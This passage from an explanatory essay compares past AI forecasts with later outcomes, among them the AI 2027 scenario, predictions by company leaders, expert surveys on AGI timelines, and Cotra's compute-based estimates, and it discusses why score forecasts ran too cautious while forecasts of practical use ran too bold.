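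Overall, progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted. A July 2026 update raised this to about 75 per cent as more data came in. Most of the scenario's descriptions also held up, including one of personal assistants that looked impressive but struggled to attract users.

The individual results varied. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, while the scenario had predicted 85. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion against $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew on schedule compared with the path the authors had meant to publish, but at only 66 per cent of the pace on the published graph, which contained an error.

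Progress at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace implies a fairly short delay. In the scenario, the move from automated programming to superintelligence runs from the start to the end of 2027, or roughly 1.7 to 2.7 years after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 2.7 to 4.1 years, which is late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, the move would run from the second half of 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected later dates, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. These dates all assume the scenario was right about what leads to superintelligence, which the measures for 2025 could not test. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own predictions, though they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and result.

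Company leaders have made bolder claims. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts and counted four as misses. Besides Hinton's forecast about radiologists, the misses were predictions that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive), that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Musk), and that it would write 90 per cent of code in 2025 (Amodei). The website picks the "loudest" predictions, so one success in five doesn't show how often such people are right.

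Agents for consumers did disappoint. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes web browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity that could act for their users but struggled to attract them, and an OpenAI shopping service that had poor results at Walmart. Agents did much better at programming. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming agent, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. This is one AI company's account of itself, and Amodei's forecast about code in general was still wrong, but it suggests that his main error was about how quickly other companies would follow. The same month, Amodei predicted that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, a period that ends in January 2027.

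Todd's rule of thumb is that advances company leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen months. But he looked at only 18 months of progress, and the forecasts about driverless cars and radiologists were off by much more.

Outsiders have sometimes underestimated how soon AI would gain practical abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on its own test, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) in the newsletter Telling the Future. Cowen's forecast looks much closer to the truth, although the newsletter's author, who works with a company that builds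 such agents, warns that recent tournaments were not strict head-to-head comparisons.

### How long-range dates move

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which their combined answers gave this a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, and the conspicuous success of these models probably brought the date forward, though the surveys cannot prove this.

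The wording of the question mattered even more. In 2023, AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and they gave an even chance by 2116. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so this date should be close to the 2047 forecast for tasks. The 69-year gap means that many respondents did not have a settled view of when either would happen.

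Forecasts about mathematics also vary with the question asked. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, which Todd cites, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance by 2040, but that question also counted AI that "substantially" assisted people. If OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 holds up, both groups' forecasts were much too late, but mathematicians have not finished checking it and who contributed what is still disputed.

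Forecast dates do not always jump after a success. When the score on the MATH benchmark rose from 7 to 50 per cent in 2022, a reader of Steinhardt's report was surprised that Metaculus's date for an Olympiad gold medal had barely moved. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also revised its forecasts only gradually. It forecast AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

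In the spring of 2026 the panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert also expected that by 2030 models would complete eight-hour programming tasks 80 per cent of the time. These experts therefore expect about twenty years to pass between reliable work on a day-long programming task and AGI, a forecast that can't be scored yet.

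### Why some forecasts were too cautious and others too bold

These results suggest that forecasts of test scores since 2021 have often been too cautious, while forecasts of general ability or practical use have often been too bold. But the two kinds of forecast tend to come from different people. Score forecasts come mostly from panels and contests, and forecasts about agents and jobs come mostly from company leaders.

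The split between forecasts of scores and forecasts of use mostly disappears when the same people make both. AI Digest's respondents were nearly right about scores on average, but they greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. According to Todd, most of the institute's panel expected workers to use AI for 4 per cent of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Even *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Forecasts of use were too low for revenue and everyday assistance, but too high for AI taking over whole jobs or alarming the public.

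Selection explains much of the boldness of public predictions. AI Impacts compared public predictions of human-level AI with surveys of similar people and found that the public predictions gave dates roughly a decade earlier. People with a striking forecast are more likely to announce it, and others are more likely to remember it if it fails. Selection cannot explain forecasters' caution about MATH in the same way, because Steinhardt chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. His choice of tests may still have mattered, since scores on new benchmarks tend to start low and often rise quickly.

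The questions differ too. A score is a number published on a known date, but "AGI" can mean many things, and the answer options can influence what people say. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, criticises a question that asked panel members to choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The post argues that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. Members who expected less would have had to pick a description they didn't believe, and a reader could take their answers as a forecast of near-AGI by 2030.

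Forecasters also underestimated how quickly the inputs to AI would grow. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI might need and when developers would have it, with a central date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with later data. She was close on what companies would spend and on the price of computing, but she assumed that better methods would make training 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the later estimate was about 200 per cent. Over five years, those rates would multiply efficiency by 3.7 and 243 respectively.

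Cotra had relied mainly on a study of how much less computing power newer programs needed to match a 2012 image classifier. According to Astral Codex Ten, developers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on that task by the time of the study, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room for improvement. She had extrapolated from the classifier to those models, so her forecast of progress was too slow. She had admitted that she spent less time on this part of her forecasting model than on any other, and by 2022 she had moved her date to 2040.

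Faster growth in inputs can explain why forecasts of scores were too low. But it makes the failed bold forecasts harder to excuse, because Altman's agents and Musk's superhuman AI did not arrive by the forecast dates even though models were improving faster than most experts had expected. Altman's forecast also depended on companies reorganising work and customers trusting the agents, and more computing power alone does not bring about either change.
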